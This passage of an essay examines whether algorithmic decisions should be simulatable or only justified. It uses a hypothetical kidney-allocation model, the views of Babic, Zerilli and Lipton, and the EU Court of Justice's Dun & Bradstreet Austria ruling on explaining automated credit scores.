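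Their other comparison is with courts. In many American appeals, the judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to find out what really motivated the decision. The trial judge may, for example, be a former prosecutor who sympathizes with the police. In the same way, people can ask whether the need for a kidney, the chance of success and the expected years of life justify a patient's place in the queue, without knowing how the model chose that place.

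Babic and colleagues allow an exception if the trial judge took a bribe. The exception is larger than they suggest, because a hidden consideration in a model can also determine a decision that is justified on other grounds. If the hospital justifies giving Boris the kidney by his longer wait, but the model chose him because Anna once drank heavily, the justification may be sound and still give the next patient with a long wait no reason to expect a kidney. A trial judge who gives a reason in one case can expect lawyers to quote it in the next, whereas the hospital's justification does not change how the model makes later decisions.

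An example from Babic and colleagues also suggests that justification and understanding are harder to separate than they think. Tom is one of 50 young, healthy Black patients in a queue with 50 older white patients in poor health. The model puts all the white patients first, and Tom is in 57th place. Babic and colleagues find this order hard to justify, but they consider the possibility that a random process produced it, which some people might accept as fair whatever the result. A fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first about once in $10^{29}$ draws, so nobody should believe that explanation without checking how the model produced the queue. A justification that appeals to a fair process therefore depends on evidence that the model followed that process.

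Babic and colleagues favour models that people can follow, such as linear models and decision trees, for critical decisions. Their main complaint is that such models can't handle inputs like images, text and large health records, so their argument is best read as advice for cases where no adequate simple model exists. In those cases, a patient passed over for a kidney should get a moral argument for the decision rather than a technical approximation of the calculation.

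### Nobody can simulate a surgeon

Some philosophers regard the demand for transparency as a double standard, since nobody can work through a surgeon's decisions either. John Zerilli and colleagues raised this concern in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), arguing that people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are, and that algorithms should be justified as we expect people to justify themselves, by giving reasons instead of describing the machinery. Lipton similarly notes that people's explanations of their own actions may be useful even though they seem unlikely to reveal how the brain works.

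Babic and colleagues describe nearly the opposite mistake. They think we ask about a machine's motives because we ask about people's motives to decide whether to trust them again. In their view, machines generally have no readily discernible motives, so the mistake is applying a human standard to them.

One reply to the charge of a double standard is that the model should be compared with a written policy, since hospitals don't usually leave the order of a transplant queue to one surgeon's intuition. In the United States, the United Network for Organ Sharing administers a national system that tries to balance competing moral considerations, and people can read its policies and argue about them. A model that nobody can follow is a step backwards from that.

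It can also be fair to require simulatability of models but not of people, because the requirement is more feasible for models. No one can make a surgeon simulatable, but an engineer can sometimes make a model simulatable without giving up much, as with the 22-weight model of the Moral Machine data. Similarly, few people object to putting flight recorders in aircraft, even though nobody can fit one to a pilot's brain.

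Models may also fail in less familiar ways. Lipton suggests that we might trust a model that makes mistakes only where people also make them, because we would expect to lose nothing by handing control to it. Hospitals have long experience of how surgeons go wrong when tired, rushed or prejudiced, but a network might fail on a pair of patients that any surgeon would find easy. A model biased against heavy drinkers would also affect patients at every hospital that uses it, not just one surgeon's patients, and running it again wouldn't provide an independent second opinion.

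The last two replies justify asking more of a model than of a person, but they don't necessarily justify asking for simulatability. A hospital could also respond to unfamiliar or widespread errors with more thorough testing. The comparison with written policies is the best argument for a procedure that people can run, because patients stand to lose such a procedure.

### A credit score in Vienna

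The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a parallel case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment about how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, so anyone using it to predict the assessment would have reached the opposite result.

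A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help determine what information the company still owed CK. The expert said the company should provide the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data would receive the same value. It should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could verify this information. With these materials, CK could presumably have worked out her own score, so the expert was asking for something very close to step-by-step simulation.

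The Court of Justice set a different requirement when it ruled that CK can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A hospital therefore couldn't meet this requirement by giving Anna 104,000 parameters. But the Court's objection is to complexity, so it applies with much less force to a rule that fits into one sentence. A hospital that gave Anna the kidney rule and the figures it used would probably have explained the procedure well enough.

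The Court does not require the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it said the judges in Vienna could also find that sufficient. Anna might learn that she would have got the kidney with an expected gain of 16 years instead of 14, or if she had waited longer than Boris's six years instead of two. Each statement gives her something different to check. If the hospital mentioned only the wait, she might never ask her doctor to look again at the estimate. Neither statement would let her work out the choice between Boris and Clara.

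The words "actually applied" also distinguish the judgment from Babic and colleagues' proposal. If the score used to refuse CK a contract differs from the one the company sent her, the company has to explain the difference, and a good argument for refusing her can't replace that explanation. The Court reasoned that people need to understand why a decision went against them before they can contest it. It had to decide only what CK needs to know to argue that the refusal was unfair, not whether it was unfair.

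The right applies only to automated decisions, so it may not cover a hospital where a doctor really makes the final choice. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. An official might then be able to reproduce the whole calculation while CK receives only a summary.
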